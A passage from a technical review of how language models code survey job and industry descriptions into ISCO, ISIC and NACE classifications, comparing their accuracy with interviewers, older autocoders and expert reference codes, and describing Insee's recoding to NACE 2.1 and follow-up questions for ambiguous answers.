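|---|---|
| Sells meat from a market stall | 4781 |
| Sells meat | 47, or uncodable at four digits |

If the model still returns 4781 for the shorter answer, the model added the stall itself. A few hundred such pairs can be used to estimate how often the system adds facts, and they require no new reference codes. The original answers serve as a control, since a model that calls everything uncodable would otherwise get a perfect score. The test only covers facts that somebody thought to remove.

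Experts should therefore also review a random sample of real records and judge whether each answer supports its code to the last digit, rather than whether they would have chosen the same code. If they find no unsupported codes among n records, and have missed none, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95 percent confidence. With 300 records, the rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 20,000 answers a year in a survey that codes 2 million.

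The explanations a model gives for its codes need their own checks. The prompt can require the model to quote the words that support the code, and a program can confirm that those words appear in the respondent's answer. This check catches invented details, such as a stall the respondent never mentioned, but not accurate quotations that don't settle the code. To test whether explanations mislead clerks, the agency can plant wrong but plausible codes among the records they review and show explanations to only half of the clerks. If the clerks who see explanations accept more of the planted errors, the agency should hide the explanation until the clerk has chosen a code.

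## Accuracy on survey answers against people and older software

A valid code can seem to fit an answer and still be wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers compare a model's codes with those experts have already given the same answers. Two studies have done this in detail with real job descriptions, one in Zambia and one with data from eastern Asia. The models did better than Zambia's interviewers and the older off-the-shelf programs, but in both studies their codes differed from the reference codes on more than a third of the records.

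### Zambia's Labour Force Survey

The Zambia Statistics Agency drew 1,059 records at random from its 2023 survey, and the officials who oversee the survey gave each one new occupation and industry codes. Rossow and colleagues used these as reference codes. They dropped 48 records with incomplete or invalid codes and set aside 11 as worked examples for the prompt, which left 1,000. Each record also had the codes the interviewer assigned in the field, so interviewers and models could be scored on the same answers.

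The seven models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Exact match, the strictest measure, is the share of records on which all four digits equal the reference code. By this measure, the models were right on 60 to 63 percent of occupations and 57 to 66 percent of industries, while the interviewers were right on 50.7 percent of occupations and about 48 percent of industries.

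Exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct code, so Rossow and colleagues also scored accuracy at each digit level. A code counts as correct at three digits if its first three digits match. The table lists each model's gain over the interviewers in percentage points.

| Model | Occupation, one digit | Occupation, four digits | Industry, two digits | Industry, four digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
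| GPT-5 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 6.8 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.4 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.9 | 10.9 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.8 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.2 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |

For occupations, Llama's whole gain over the interviewers appears at the first digit, so the interviewers must often have put people in the wrong broad group. For industries, Llama was no better than the interviewers at choosing the broad group but was 9 points ahead at four digits, with most of the gain coming from the last two digits.

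### Comparing two coders on the same records

The models and the interviewers coded the same 1,000 answers, so they are best compared record by record. Only records where one was right and the other wrong help show which is more accurate. The counts below are for GPT-4.1 on occupation, calculated from the published gain and its standard error, so they may be off by a record or two.

| | Interviewer matched the expert | Interviewer did not | Total |
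|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 matched the expert | 415 | 210 | 625 |
| GPT-4.1 did not | 92 | 283 | 375 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test, which Rossow and colleagues used, needs only the two counts on which the coders differ. With b = 210 and c = 92:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 117² ÷ 302 = 45.3

If the model and the interviewers were equally accurate, a value above 10.8 would occur less than once in a thousand samples.

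The paired method matters most when two systems have similar scores. On industry, GPT-5 mini scored 65.5 percent and GPT-5 Nano about 62.2 percent, each with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Although those margins overlap, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, because GPT-5 mini was right on about 60 of the roughly 87 records that only one of the models coded correctly. The two models did not differ significantly on occupation.

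### What the Zambian gain may overstate

The interviewers heard the respondent's whole account, whereas the experts and the models had only the few words the interviewer wrote down. Rossow and colleagues treat this as a handicap for the models, since a perfect interviewer would know more than any reader of the notes. It can also help the models. Suppose a butcher describes the shop to an interviewer, who picks the code for a shop (4721) but writes only "retail sale of meat products". An expert in Lusaka, who sees only those words, assumes a market stall and picks 4781. The model also picks 4781, because its prompt includes the same assumption in a worked example. The test then counts the model as right and the interviewer as wrong, though the interviewer had the true code.

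It is unknown how often this happened, but the industry results are what one would expect if it happened often. The codes for a stall and a shop differ only after the first two digits, which is where the models gained least. The results would look similar if hurried interviewers had picked carelessly among the detailed codes. To distinguish these explanations, the agency could call back a sample of respondents and ask where they sell. Coding during the interview, as *SOCbot* (2026) does with a language model in the questionnaire software, would also remove the difference in information.

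In their presentation of the study, Rossow and colleagues acknowledge that the reference codes may contain errors and that they have no measure of agreement between annotators. Without double coding, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 35 to 40 percent comes from model errors. Random mistakes in the reference codes would lower every method's score and shrink the gap between them, so the true gap could be larger than 11.8 points. Assumptions that the experts share with the prompt would inflate the gap.

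Rossow and colleagues also developed their method on the records they later used for scoring. In June 2025, they published a version of the paper with results for GPT-4 Turbo on all 1,059 records. Before the October version, they ran several models on random sets of 100 records to find typical mistakes. They removed the 11 worked examples, but they had written the instructions with this sample's problems in mind, and they warn that scores may be lower on other data. The sample is unweighted, although the survey covers some provinces more heavily than others, and the study does not compare the models with an older autocoder.

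The interviewers' codes aren't necessarily good, but the 17.1 points are a gain in agreement with the head office's reading of short notes, and an agency that expects accuracy to rise by as much may be disappointed. This matters because switching to GPT-5 mini would also change the published shares of several sectors.

### The AsiaLymph job histories

Langezaal and colleagues ran a much larger test. Their system, OPERAG, coded 36,062 job descriptions from AsiaLymph. Participants had described their jobs in Chinese, typically in about ten words covering the title, tasks, employer and main product. Two study centres independently coded each job to a Taiwanese classification, and a third expert settled disagreements. The texts were then translated into English and the codes converted to ISCO-88.

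OPERAG used one model, Qwen3-14B, and had no coded examples. CASCOT was the best of the three older programs at every digit level.

| Digit level | OPERAG | CASCOT |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70.7% | 58.1% |
| Two | 64.7% | 51.4% |
| Three | 55.8% | 33.3% |
| Four | 42.6% | 26.0% |

The language model accounts for only part of OPERAG's advantage of nearly 17 points at four digits. OPERAG also read all the text fields, while the older programs used only job titles, and a title such as "operator" is hard to interpret without knowing the product.

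By two estimates, OPERAG was well behind the human coders. Langezaal and colleagues describe its 42.6 percent as approaching human performance because pairs of coding centres agreed on 51 to 56 percent of the jobs. But the human figure compares one centre with another, while OPERAG's compares it with the final code, after an expert had settled the disagreements. If the expert sided with each centre equally often, each centre would match the final code on all the jobs they agreed on and half of the rest, or about 75 to 78 percent. This overstates the centres' accuracy, since they helped to produce the final codes. The square-root estimate puts each centre's accuracy slightly lower, at 71 to 75 percent. Even if only 80 percent of the final codes were right, OPERAG's accuracy would be about 53 percent (0.426 ÷ 0.80).

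There are reasons to expect a gap. The coders worked from the original Chinese, could see a person's other jobs, and may have looked up employers online. They had no previous experience and learned through feedback, which probably gave them shared habits that an outside system would lack.

A classifier can learn such habits. *Artificial intelligence exceeds humans in epidemiological job coding* describes OPERAS, an earlier system whose developers trained one of its classifiers on the AsiaLymph records. According to Langezaal and colleagues, this classifier reached 61 percent on ISCO-88, over 18 points above OPERAG. It had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, but an agency with a large stock of its own coded answers would have the same advantage.

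### When wrong codes do little harm

Epidemiologists use the AsiaLymph codes mainly to estimate who was exposed to dust, fumes or chemicals at work. They look up each code in a job-exposure matrix, a table that gives the likely exposure for every occupation. Many wrong codes have the same exposure entry as the right one, so OPERAG assigned the correct exposure status for 89.9 to 98.6 percent of the jobs, depending on the substance.

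Most of these percentages look better than they are, because for ten of the twelve kinds of exposure in the matrix, most jobs have none. The figure for aromatic solvents was 89.9 percent, but only 8,635 of the jobs were exposed, so a program that marked every job as unexposed would have been right 76 percent of the time without finding any exposed workers. OPERAG was right for 72.7 percent of the exposed jobs. An agency that counts a small occupation faces the same problem and should always score the people in that occupation separately.

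### Scores by occupation group

A single accuracy figure can hide groups that a system almost never codes correctly. Here are the results for the ten ISCO-88 major groups, at four digits:

| Major group | Share of jobs | OPERAG | CASCOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and senior officials | 4.5% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Professionals | 7.1% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 15.0% | 27.8% | 16.0% |
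| Clerks | 9.3% | 38.0% | 17.8% |
| Service and sales workers | 13.0% | 62.3% | 54.5% |
| Skilled agricultural workers | 12.9% | 23.3% | 9.6% |
| Craft workers | 11.9% | 45.8% | 27.8% |
| Machine operators | 16.7% | 45.2% | 27.9% |
| Elementary occupations | 7.4% | 46.7% | 22.7% |
| Armed forces | 2.1% | 84.4% | not reported |

Occupations with distinctive names are easy to code. OPERAG correctly coded 95.1 percent of primary school teachers and 83.5 percent of doctors. Testing it mainly on professionals would give an agency a very misleading impression of how well it codes farmers.

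Accuracy by group answers only half the question. It counts how many jobs in a category the system found, which statisticians call recall. The other half is precision, the share of jobs the system put in the category that belong there. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Field crop and vegetable growers (6111) show why both recall and precision matter. OPERAG correctly coded 67.2 percent of the jobs with this reference code, or about 530 of roughly 790. But it also gave 6111 to about 1,210 jobs with the reference code 6110, crop growers in general. At most about 30 percent of the jobs it coded as 6111 (530 of 1,740) had that reference code. Despite the fairly high recall, a table built from OPERAG's codes would have more than twice as many field crop growers as one built from the reference codes.

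Macro-averaged F1 gives every code the same weight, however rare. OPERAG's was 0.39 at four digits, and 55 rare codes had an F1 of zero. Reliable results for rare codes require a large test sample. If an occupation makes up 2 percent of the workforce, a sample of 1,000 has about 20 such workers, and a score of 50 percent for them has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The Zambian sample is too small to give reliable results for rare codes, as Rossow and colleagues acknowledge.

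### Why the codes were wrong

Four codes account for more than a quarter of OPERAG's errors: crop growers in general (6110), administrative associate professionals not elsewhere classified (3439), directors and chief executives (1210), and bookkeepers (3433). These codes cover about 16 percent of the jobs, and OPERAG coded almost none of those jobs correctly. Its accuracy on all other jobs was about 50 percent.

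**Skill levels.** OPERAG coded 55.5 percent of the bookkeepers as accounting and bookkeeping clerks (4121) and 20.2 percent as accountants (2411). ISCO's first digit largely reflects skill, so a mistake about skill puts a job in the wrong group at the broadest level. "I look after the books for a shop" could describe a bookkeeper, a clerk or an accountant. Human coders could use the person's other jobs as a clue, while OPERAG was given one job at a time. Somebody who had never done accounting work before is less likely to be an accountant, whatever the job title.

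Managers' answers seldom mention the size of their company, which separates directors (1210) from managers of small firms. The search that shortlisted five codes made this problem worse. A description such as "factory chief" resembles the entry for general managers of small manufacturing firms (1312), and ISCO-88 has no equally close match for larger companies. The shortlist therefore filled up with small-firm codes and was unlikely to include 1210.

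Some occupations differ only in a detail that people don't think to mention. OPERAG correctly coded 24.4 percent of sewing-machine operators (8263) and coded another 30.1 percent as sewers and embroiderers (7436), who are classed as craft workers. The answer "sewing clothes" leaves out whether the person used a machine. For group 3439, a "not elsewhere classified" group, the search often left the correct code off the list of candidate codes.

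In early tests in Zambia, the models seemed to lack information about cassava, a staple food there. Most also miscoded a kachasu brewer. The correct coding depends on two facts about kachasu. It is a distilled drink, so the industry is 1101 rather than brewing, and it is illegal in Zambia, so the brewer probably doesn't sell it in a shop or market. The final prompt included both cases with their answers. The published scores therefore reflect some help with local knowledge, and an agency that skips this step should expect lower scores.

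Rossow and colleagues found records where their knowledge of Zambia favoured a model's code over the expert's reference code. The prompt also contains a doubtful rule, which codes a plain "soldier" as 0110, commissioned officers, assuming that Zambian soldiers are commissioned unless the record states otherwise. ISCO-08 has a separate code, 0310, for other ranks, and most soldiers in any army are not officers. Without the rule, a model that chose 0310 would be marked wrong for giving the better answer.

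More text from the respondent would help with the sewing machine cases, and a lookup of employers would help with the director cases. The 6110 problem partly reflects coding conventions, and one sentence in the prompt might fix it. A stronger model alone would do little for any of these problems.

### Other comparisons with older software

Older programs often leave hard records uncoded, which makes their accuracy look high. According to ONS Data Science Campus's *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*, the tool that ONS built for the 2021 census codes about 65 percent of occupation answers and 55 percent of industry answers, with a reported accuracy of over 90 percent. Of 100 occupation answers, it therefore gets at least 58 right and at most 7 wrong, and leaves 35 for people to code. The best model in Zambia got about 62 right and 38 wrong. The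 data and classifications differ, so the results can't be compared directly, but an agency with enough clerks may well prefer the ONS tool's result.

A conference paper listed by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, compared embeddings from language models with OccuCoDe, an older German coding tool. Each suggested five codes per answer. Both had the correct code among the five in 55 percent of cases, but OccuCoDe more often ranked it first. Where OccuCoDe found nothing, the embeddings suggested the correct occupation 45 percent of the time. In 60 percent of cases, the two lists shared at most two codes. This is a good reason to use the older tool first and a language model for the answers it can't handle.

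Language models may have the clearest advantage on answers that older tools were not built to handle. In *From Job Titles to ISCO Codes*, Bach, Klamm and colleagues (2025) used a survey of Afghan and Syrian refugees who had recently arrived in Germany. A language model cleaned up the job descriptions, a search retrieved candidate ISCO codes, and a model then chose one and justified the choice. Bach and colleagues report high agreement with expert codes and robust results across languages. The strength of this result depends on the digit level and on how often two experts would agree on such answers. For ordinary German answers at four digits, professional coders agreed with each other only about half the time.

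### When reviewers see the model's code first

The highest published accuracy is 94 to 97 percent, which *An AI-Driven Lens on The Demand side of the Egyptian Labor Market* (El-Lawah, Habashy and colleagues, 2025) reports for JobIt-CLF, a system that assigns four-digit ISCO-08 codes to online job adverts. The system, from the Egyptian Center for Economic Studies, works down the classification from the first digit and looks up the official definitions at each step.

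That would be about 30 points higher than the best model scored in Zambia on the same classification. Part of the difference comes from the text, since an employer's advert has a title, a description and a list of skills, while an interviewer may write down four words. The text can't explain all of it, because Langezaal and colleagues cite another retrieval system that coded 36,000 job adverts to ISCO-08 and reached only 58 percent.

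The rest probably comes from how El-Lawah and colleagues checked the codes. They had a more advanced language model review 10,000 of the system's classifications, so that model must have seen the codes it was judging. A senior economist also "independently reviewed" 500 adverts. They don't say whether the economist chose a code before seeing the system's, though "reviewed" suggests not. For an earlier and much simpler system, which sorted jobs into white-collar and blue-collar, economists classified 300 adverts themselves, and the team then compared the results. Agreement was 90 percent. Under the same check, agreement would probably be lower for the newer system, which has to choose among 436 codes instead of two.

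A reviewer who sees the system's code judges whether it is acceptable, rather than which code is best. Suppose 60 of 100 adverts fit only one code, 40 fit two codes equally well, and the system always picks one that fits. An expert who codes the adverts without seeing the system's choices will match it on all of the first 60 and about half of the other 40, or about 80 percent overall. A reviewer who sees the codes will accept all 100, though neither person has made a mistake. Reviewers also tend to go along with plausible suggestions, so they will accept some codes that don't fit.

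*Improving Occupational ISCO Classification of Multilingual Swiss Job Postings*, by Gnehm and Clematide, reports a gap in the same direction. Their system matched existing labels on 58.3 percent of adverts, but reached a precision of up to 80 percent on other data that GPT and human raters checked. Errors in the existing labels also lowered the first figure, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of seeing the code.

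Showing raters the codes is less of a problem when the aim is to rank two systems. Suppose raters who can see the codes accept 80 percent of a language model's codes and 73 percent of an older program's. The raters' leniency raises both percentages, so the 7-point difference is more trustworthy than either one.

Blind verification avoids much of the difficulty. An expert sees the answer with two codes in random order, one from a person and one from the model, and judges whether each is acceptable without knowing its source. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) applies this method to messages from education, where the codes of three trained people are an unreliable standard. After three rounds of practice together, the coders' overlap (the codes they shared on a message, divided by all the codes they gave it) was still only 0.52. A statistical agency could use the method to measure acceptance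 rates for clerks and the model in the same way. Adding some deliberately wrong codes would show how often the experts accept errors.

### Newer models

The newest models in the Zambian test and Qwen3-14B came out in 2025, and none of the accuracy figures above is for a model released in 2026. The Zambian results suggest that the large improvements in models since then may raise accuracy less than one would expect. GPT-5 scored only 0.4 points higher than the much older GPT-4 Turbo on occupation, though it scored 6.7 points higher on industry. More expensive models were not always more accurate. GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-4 Turbo on both classifications, though it cost $1.07 per 1,000 records and GPT-4 Turbo cost $137.

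Rossow and colleagues may be too pessimistic in believing that they have reached the maximum possible accuracy on their data. They attribute the remaining errors mostly to vague answers and faulty reference codes, but the interviewer's code matched the expert's on 92 of the 375 occupation records that GPT-4.1 missed. Some of those matches were luck, and some came from things the interviewer heard but didn't write down. A better model could probably have coded others from the text.

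A newer model could also get facts that these models lacked. Langezaal and colleagues suggest letting the system search the web, so it can check how large a company is before coding someone as a director or as the manager of a small firm. An agency that tries this should give the human coders in the test the same access, or whichever side has more information will again have an advantage.

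## Recoding records when a classification is revised

When an agency revises a classification, even an accurate trained autocoder becomes unusable for the new version, because it can output only the old codes and its training examples are all labeled with them.

Insee has faced both a revised classification and an easier problem, a change in how owners describe their businesses. In 2023 France moved business registration to a single online portal, and owners began to write full sentences instead of a word like "bakery". Insee's older software, which compared descriptions with stored examples, could then code only 30 percent of them. A fastText classifier raised the share to 80 percent, according to Tayebjee, Couralet and colleagues in *fastText, tout juste en production et déjà obsolète?*. Because the code list had not changed, Insee could train the classifier on about 10 million records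 it had already coded.

A revision removes this option. Insee trained its current classifier on 2.7 million records coded in NACE 2.0, but the classifier now has to produce NACE 2.1 codes. France's version of NACE, the NAF, divides some four-digit classes into sub-classes. The new NAF takes effect in January 2027, according to *De nouvelles nomenclatures d’activités* (Masson, 2026).

### Old codes with several successors

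A correspondence table lists the new codes that can replace each old one. Eurostat's *Use of NACE Rev. 2.1 in European statistics* describes the table that the EU's statistical office and its national partners drew up for this revision. In the French version, most old codes have a single successor:

| Successors in the new list | Number of old codes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 551 |
| 2 | 109 |
| 3 to 5 | 60 |
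| 6 to 9 | 7 |
| 21 to 38 | 5 |

A program can swap the old code for the new one without reading the description for the 551 codes in the first row, which make up 75 percent of the list. But the codes that split are among the most heavily used, covering 52 percent of the training records, or about 1.4 million. Insee's experts recoded about 30,000 records by hand, which is 2 percent of that number.

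Retail changed most. The new list no longer separates shops, market stalls and online sellers, and groups retailers mainly by product. Butchers with stalls and butchers with shops had different codes under NACE 2.0 but now share one, so the meat seller's answer no longer needs to include whether the business is a stall or a shop. The change to product groups probably explains why some old codes have more than 20 successors. An old code for online sales doesn't show what the firm sells, so any of the new product codes could replace it.

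The revision increased the number of sub-classes from 732 to 747. The official count for the new list is 747, according to Masson, made up of 576 classes that France leaves whole and 171 sub-classes from the other 75. An older Insee presentation gives 732 for the old list, which matches the total of the table above. Insee's 2025 slides have 732 before the revision and 746 after it, while its 2026 slides have those two numbers the wrong way round.

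### From the old code to the new one

Insee's method, which it calls rule-based augmented generation, uses the correspondence table in place of a search. For each record that the table alone can't settle:

1. A program retrieves the owner's description of the business, any further details such as the legal form, and the old code.
2. It looks up the old code's successors, which become the candidate list.
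3. It pastes the official explanatory notes for each candidate into the prompt.
4. The model picks one candidate, or none if the description is too vague. It also reports whether the old code fits the description and how confident it is, from 0 to 1.
5. The program checks the response.

Insee runs these steps with three model set-ups and takes a majority vote.

Insee gives an example with three candidate codes: physiotherapy (86.95), traditional and alternative medicine (86.96), and other human health activities n.e.c. (86.99). The note for 86.95 includes medical massage and excludes osteopaths and non-medical massage parlours. With this note, a model can rule out physiotherapy for an osteopath, which it might not do from the title alone. The note doesn't help when the description is just "massage". If the business is a massage parlour that somebody wrongly coded as health care years ago,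 all three candidates are wrong.

The question about the old code is meant to catch earlier coding mistakes. In the 2025 version of the prompt, Insee instructed the model to mark the old code as valid whenever it could find a new one. This weakens the check, because a wrong old code can easily have a successor that looks plausible. An agency that wants to find old mistakes should have the model assess the old code before showing it the candidate new codes.

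The prompt also tells the model to code only the first activity in the description, which may not be the one that adds the most value.

### The test against expert codes

Insee scored the models on the records that its experts had recoded, so the test leaves out the half of the register that was easy to recode. A code counts as correct only if it matches the expert's code at the most detailed level.

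| Set-up | Iterations per second | Correct, all records | Correct, when the expert's code was on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 13 | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, reasoning before it answers | about 1 | 75.7% | 84.1% |
| Gemma | 8 | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Majority vote | | 78.3% | 86.9% |

With this many records, the margin of error is about half a point either way, so the three set-ups are practically equal and the vote is clearly better. Part of the remaining error comes from the reference codes, since three experts who coded the same descriptions all agreed on only 62 percent of them.

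The candidate list accounts for much of the accuracy. If all the old codes that split were equally common, a random pick from the list would be right about 40 percent of the time whenever the list included the right code. Giving every record the most common successor of its old code would be a harder baseline to beat. Any agency with an expert-coded sample can calculate that baseline's accuracy, and should do so before paying for a language model.

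The vote is slow. If one iteration codes one record and Insee runs one copy of each model, a million records take about 21 hours with Qwen, 35 hours with Gemma, and almost 12 days with Qwen when it reasons first. Reasoning improved Qwen's own score by only half a point. Two of the three votes also come from Qwen, so if it makes the same mistake with and without reasoning, it outvotes Gemma. Replacing the reasoning run with an unrelated third model might improve the vote more and take less time.

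Insee's documents differ on which models these were. The slides list Qwen3-6-35B and Gemma4-26B, where the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. The project page, Insee's *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026), lists Qwen3-235B and Gemma4-27B. The slides are probably right, because a Qwen model nine times the size of Gemma is unlikely to run faster. An earlier version of the code, InseeFrLab's *CAG vs RAG* (2024), supported three other models. Anyone who wants to repeat the test needs the exact versions from Insee.

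### The official list against a search

In its retrieval test, Insee used a search to supply the candidates and ran Qwen on 28,499 of these records, which allows a direct comparison with the official list. The last two rows are derived from the first three.

| | Official list | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Right code on the list | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Right code picked, when on the list | 83.4% | 78.1% |
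| Coded correctly | 75.3% | 65.3% |
| Wrong because the code was missing | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Wrong because the model chose badly | 14.7% | 18.2% |

Insee concluded that the search was the bottleneck, partly because it put the gap in the model's choices at 3 points, but its own percentages differ by 5.3 points (83.4 − 78.1). Accuracy would have risen from 65 to about 70 percent if the search had found the right code as often as the official list did (0.900 × 0.781). It would also have risen to about 70 percent if the model had instead chosen as well from the search results as it did from the official list (0.835 × 0.834). The two causes therefore matter about equally, and a better search alone would close only about half of the gap in accuracy.

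The model probably chose worse after a search because the choice was harder. The official list often has only two candidates, while the search always returned five, all chosen for their resemblance to the description. A better search may return wrong candidates that resemble the description even more closely.

For 10 percent of the records, the expert's code was not on the official list of successors to the old code. Insee attributes this to mistakes in the old codes. A model that chooses from that list cannot correct these records, but a search can because it doesn't depend on the old code. An agency could use the official list by default and run a search only when the model flags that the old code doesn't fit the description. Insee has not published a test of this combination.

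### The models' confidence in their own answers

The confidence figure in each response did not work as a filter for bad codes in any of the three set-ups, although Insee had hoped it would. The models were overconfident and gave correct and incorrect codes similar scores. When Insee raised the threshold, it lost records faster than it gained accuracy.

Insee's trained classifier gives much more reliable confidence scores than the language model. Tayebjee and colleagues tested the classifier's scores on 300,000 descriptions and found that they closely matched its accuracy, so that codes with a score of 80 percent were right about 80 percent of the time. The two models differ because training on millions of coded records pushes the classifier's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, while the language model writes a score such as "0.92" as it writes any other text. Insee's procedure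 does nothing to make that number match how often the language model is right.

### Training a classifier on machine-made labels

The language models are too slow and expensive for Insee to run on every new registration, so it uses their codes as labels to train a classifier. The new training set has about 1.3 million labels from the correspondence table and 1.0 million from the language models. The retrained classifier reached about 80 percent accuracy on a representative set of NACE 2.1 records, the same as the old classifier reached on the old classification. Insee concludes that such labels can replace manual coding early in a transition. The method may be more accurate than this result suggests, because Insee trained the tested version on an earlier, worse set of labels.

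A classifier can reach 80 percent even though the language models' vote was right on only 78 percent, partly because the test includes records with a single successor, which are easier. Random mistakes in the labels also tend to cancel out, as the clerks' mistakes did in the injury reports. But if the models make a systematic mistake, such as labeling nearly every "massage" as physiotherapy, the classifier will learn it as a rule and apply it to every new firm.

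A classifier trained on labels from language models estimates how often those models would choose a code, which may differ from how often the code is right. Its confidence scores may match the labels perfectly and still be too high, so an agency has to check them again on records that experts have coded. Insee's 80 percent accuracy figure may have the same problem. Insee doesn't state who coded its representative test set, and if the same language models did, the figure would partly measure how well the classifier imitates them.

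Old errors also enter through the table, because no person or model rereads the descriptions behind the 1.3 million labels that came from a simple swap of codes. If 10 percent of those old codes are wrong, as in the test, about 130,000 wrong labels enter the new training set, and about 85 percent of all the labels are right. Firms may notice some errors in their own codes, because Insee has let them look up their future code online since January 2026 and they have a right to contest it (Insee, 2025).

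The training set also has two gaps. Of the 1.4 million records with splitting codes, the language models labelled 1.0 million. Going by the scores, the models rejected only about 4 to 6 percent of the test descriptions as too vague to code, too few to explain the 0.4 million missing records. If the missing records are mostly vague, the classifier was trained on clearer descriptions than it will meet in use. The second gap is that 51 of the 732 old codes have no records in the new register's data, so the codes that replace them may have no training examples. For rare classes, Statistics Spain trained on the official notes and on descriptions written by language models, and that approach would also fit here.

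### How other offices recoded their registers

Other offices relied more on businesses. Barragán and colleagues describe how Statistics Spain added a question about the new code to two large business surveys and sent a special survey to 110,000 businesses whose old code splits into more than one new code. The resulting labels come from people who know the business but may not know the classification. Spain's autocoder, CodIA, also accepts the old code as an optional input.

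Sweden let firms recode themselves online but didn't expect all of them to do so. For the rest, it applied fixed rules to clear cases and then used a language model, with human oversight, to match descriptions to activities. A separate statistical model filled in remaining codes using other information in the register, such as the education of a firm's employees, and experts coded some units by hand. Statistics Sweden says it didn't rely on a single model because it needs accurate and explainable codes, its texts are poor, and it had no coded examples. Swedish authorities also use the register for administration, so the code has to be right for each firm, not only on average, according to *Quality Assurance of the Re-coding to NACE Rev. 2.1* (2025).

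Denmark used hardly any AI for its main recoding. A program searched company names, annual accounts and websites for keywords that pointed to one of the new codes replacing the old one. Where this failed, Statistics Denmark assigned a new code according to probabilities from a survey of affected firms. Finland tested a trained classifier and a language model on owners' descriptions, and both reached about 72 percent accuracy, according to Nielsen, Møller and colleagues, in *Nordic Approaches to AI-Supported Economic Activity Classification after NACE Rev. 2.1*. The language model needed no coded examples, so Finland could also use it for activities with few businesses. The test doesn't show which would be more accurate with more data. The figure isn't comparable with Insee's because the records differ.

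Offices also have to translate new codes back into old ones, because registers had to switch to NACE 2.1 by the end of 2025 but statistics are moving over gradually. The Statistical Office of the Slovak Republic will keep both codes in its register until the end of 2028. In Denmark and Sweden, a new firm receives only a new code, and a program adds the old code that most often went with it during the recoding. Suppose that 60 percent of the firms with a certain new code came from old code A and 40 percent from old code B. Every new firm with that code then gets A, so B appears to shrink for as long as the office keeps the old series going. Finland coded every establishment under both lists for one year, so it can measure this error against real data.

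### Matching two codebooks with language models

Most of these methods start from a correspondence table, but some revisions come with an incomplete one. Statistics Denmark's table for two editions of its detailed occupation list, with 570 and 559 codes, links only 332 pairs. Ma, Huang and Haensch (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Advance Crosswalks?*, tested whether four small open models could match the titles in the two editions. Each model first rated the similarity of every old title to every new one, about 319,000 pairs, on a five-point scale. It then chose one match for each old title from the new titles it had rated "extremely" or "very" similar.

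The best model, Qwen2.5 7B, reached an F1 of 70.0 out of 100 on the official pairs, and the worst, Mistral 7B, reached 40.6. A simple comparison of embeddings scored 57.1. The models often disagreed with one another, with kappas between 0.33 and 0.56. Newer and larger models may well do better, especially if they are also given the definitions, since the tested models had only the titles.

The test covers the easier part of the job, because the 332 pairs are those Statistics Denmark considered equivalent. The method also returns at most one match per old code, so it can't represent an old code that splits into several new ones, and these codes make a revision difficult. A wrong row in the table would miscode every record with that old code. But a draft table has only a few hundred rows, so experts can check each one, as Ma and colleagues intended.

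## Follow-up questions that make an answer codable

A better model or prompt can't supply a fact that the respondent left out. In the 119 experiments by Kononykhina and colleagues, respondents' wording mattered more than any choice of model or design. *Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding* (2026) covers 1,195 adults in England who answered a survey twice and stayed in the same job in between. Office coders, who work from the written answers after the interview, agreed with each other on 95.1 percent of the four-digit codes but gave only 73.7 percent of respondents the same code both times. Since the coders rarely disagreed about the same text, most of the difference probably comes from people describing the same job differently.

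Surveys usually ask for a short description of the job and then for the main tasks. An agency can try to improve these questions, since research cited in *The Impact of Question Framing on the Performance of Automatic Occupation Coding* (2025) found that the phrasing affects how long and specific the answers are. But asking everybody for more detail can make coding less consistent, since German coding agencies agreed less often on how to code longer answers. A language model can instead read each answer during the interview and ask only for the missing fact.

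### From "I work in a school" to a code

Suppose a respondent writes only "I work in a school". Here are some of the jobs that fit, with their ISIC Rev. 4 and ISCO-08 codes:

| Job | Industry | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches a class in a primary school | 8510 | 2341 |
| Helps the teacher in a primary school | 8510 | 5312 |
| Teaches in a secondary school | 8521 | 2330 |
| Cleans a secondary school | 8521 | 9112 |
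| Teaches at a driving school | 8549 | 5165 |

The system first has to detect that the answer is ambiguous. It retrieves candidate codes, and the model checks whether the answer rules out all but one. The industry candidates all fall in division 85 (education), so an agency that needs only two-digit codes can code the answer without a follow-up question. But the occupation candidates differ even at the first digit.

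The model then needs to ask a question that separates the candidates. "What do you mainly do there?" is better here than "What type of school is it?", which would settle the industry but not the occupation. If the respondent replies "I help the teacher with the youngest children", the occupation is 5312 (teachers' aides). The reply also nearly settles the industry, because ISIC puts nursery and primary schools in the same class. The British SIC separates them, so a British survey would need one more question.

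Finally, the model codes the job from both answers. If the second reply is just "I'm on the staff", the system should store 85 for industry and leave the occupation uncoded. Any occupation code would be an unsupported guess, and another question would annoy the respondent.

The first step, recognizing that an answer is ambiguous, is the weakest. If a model interprets a McDonald's worker's answer of "crew member" as a ship's deck crew, it detects no ambiguity and generates no follow-up question. Asking the model to rate its confidence may not help either, because Insee found that its models gave similar confidence scores to correct and incorrect codes.

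### SOCbot

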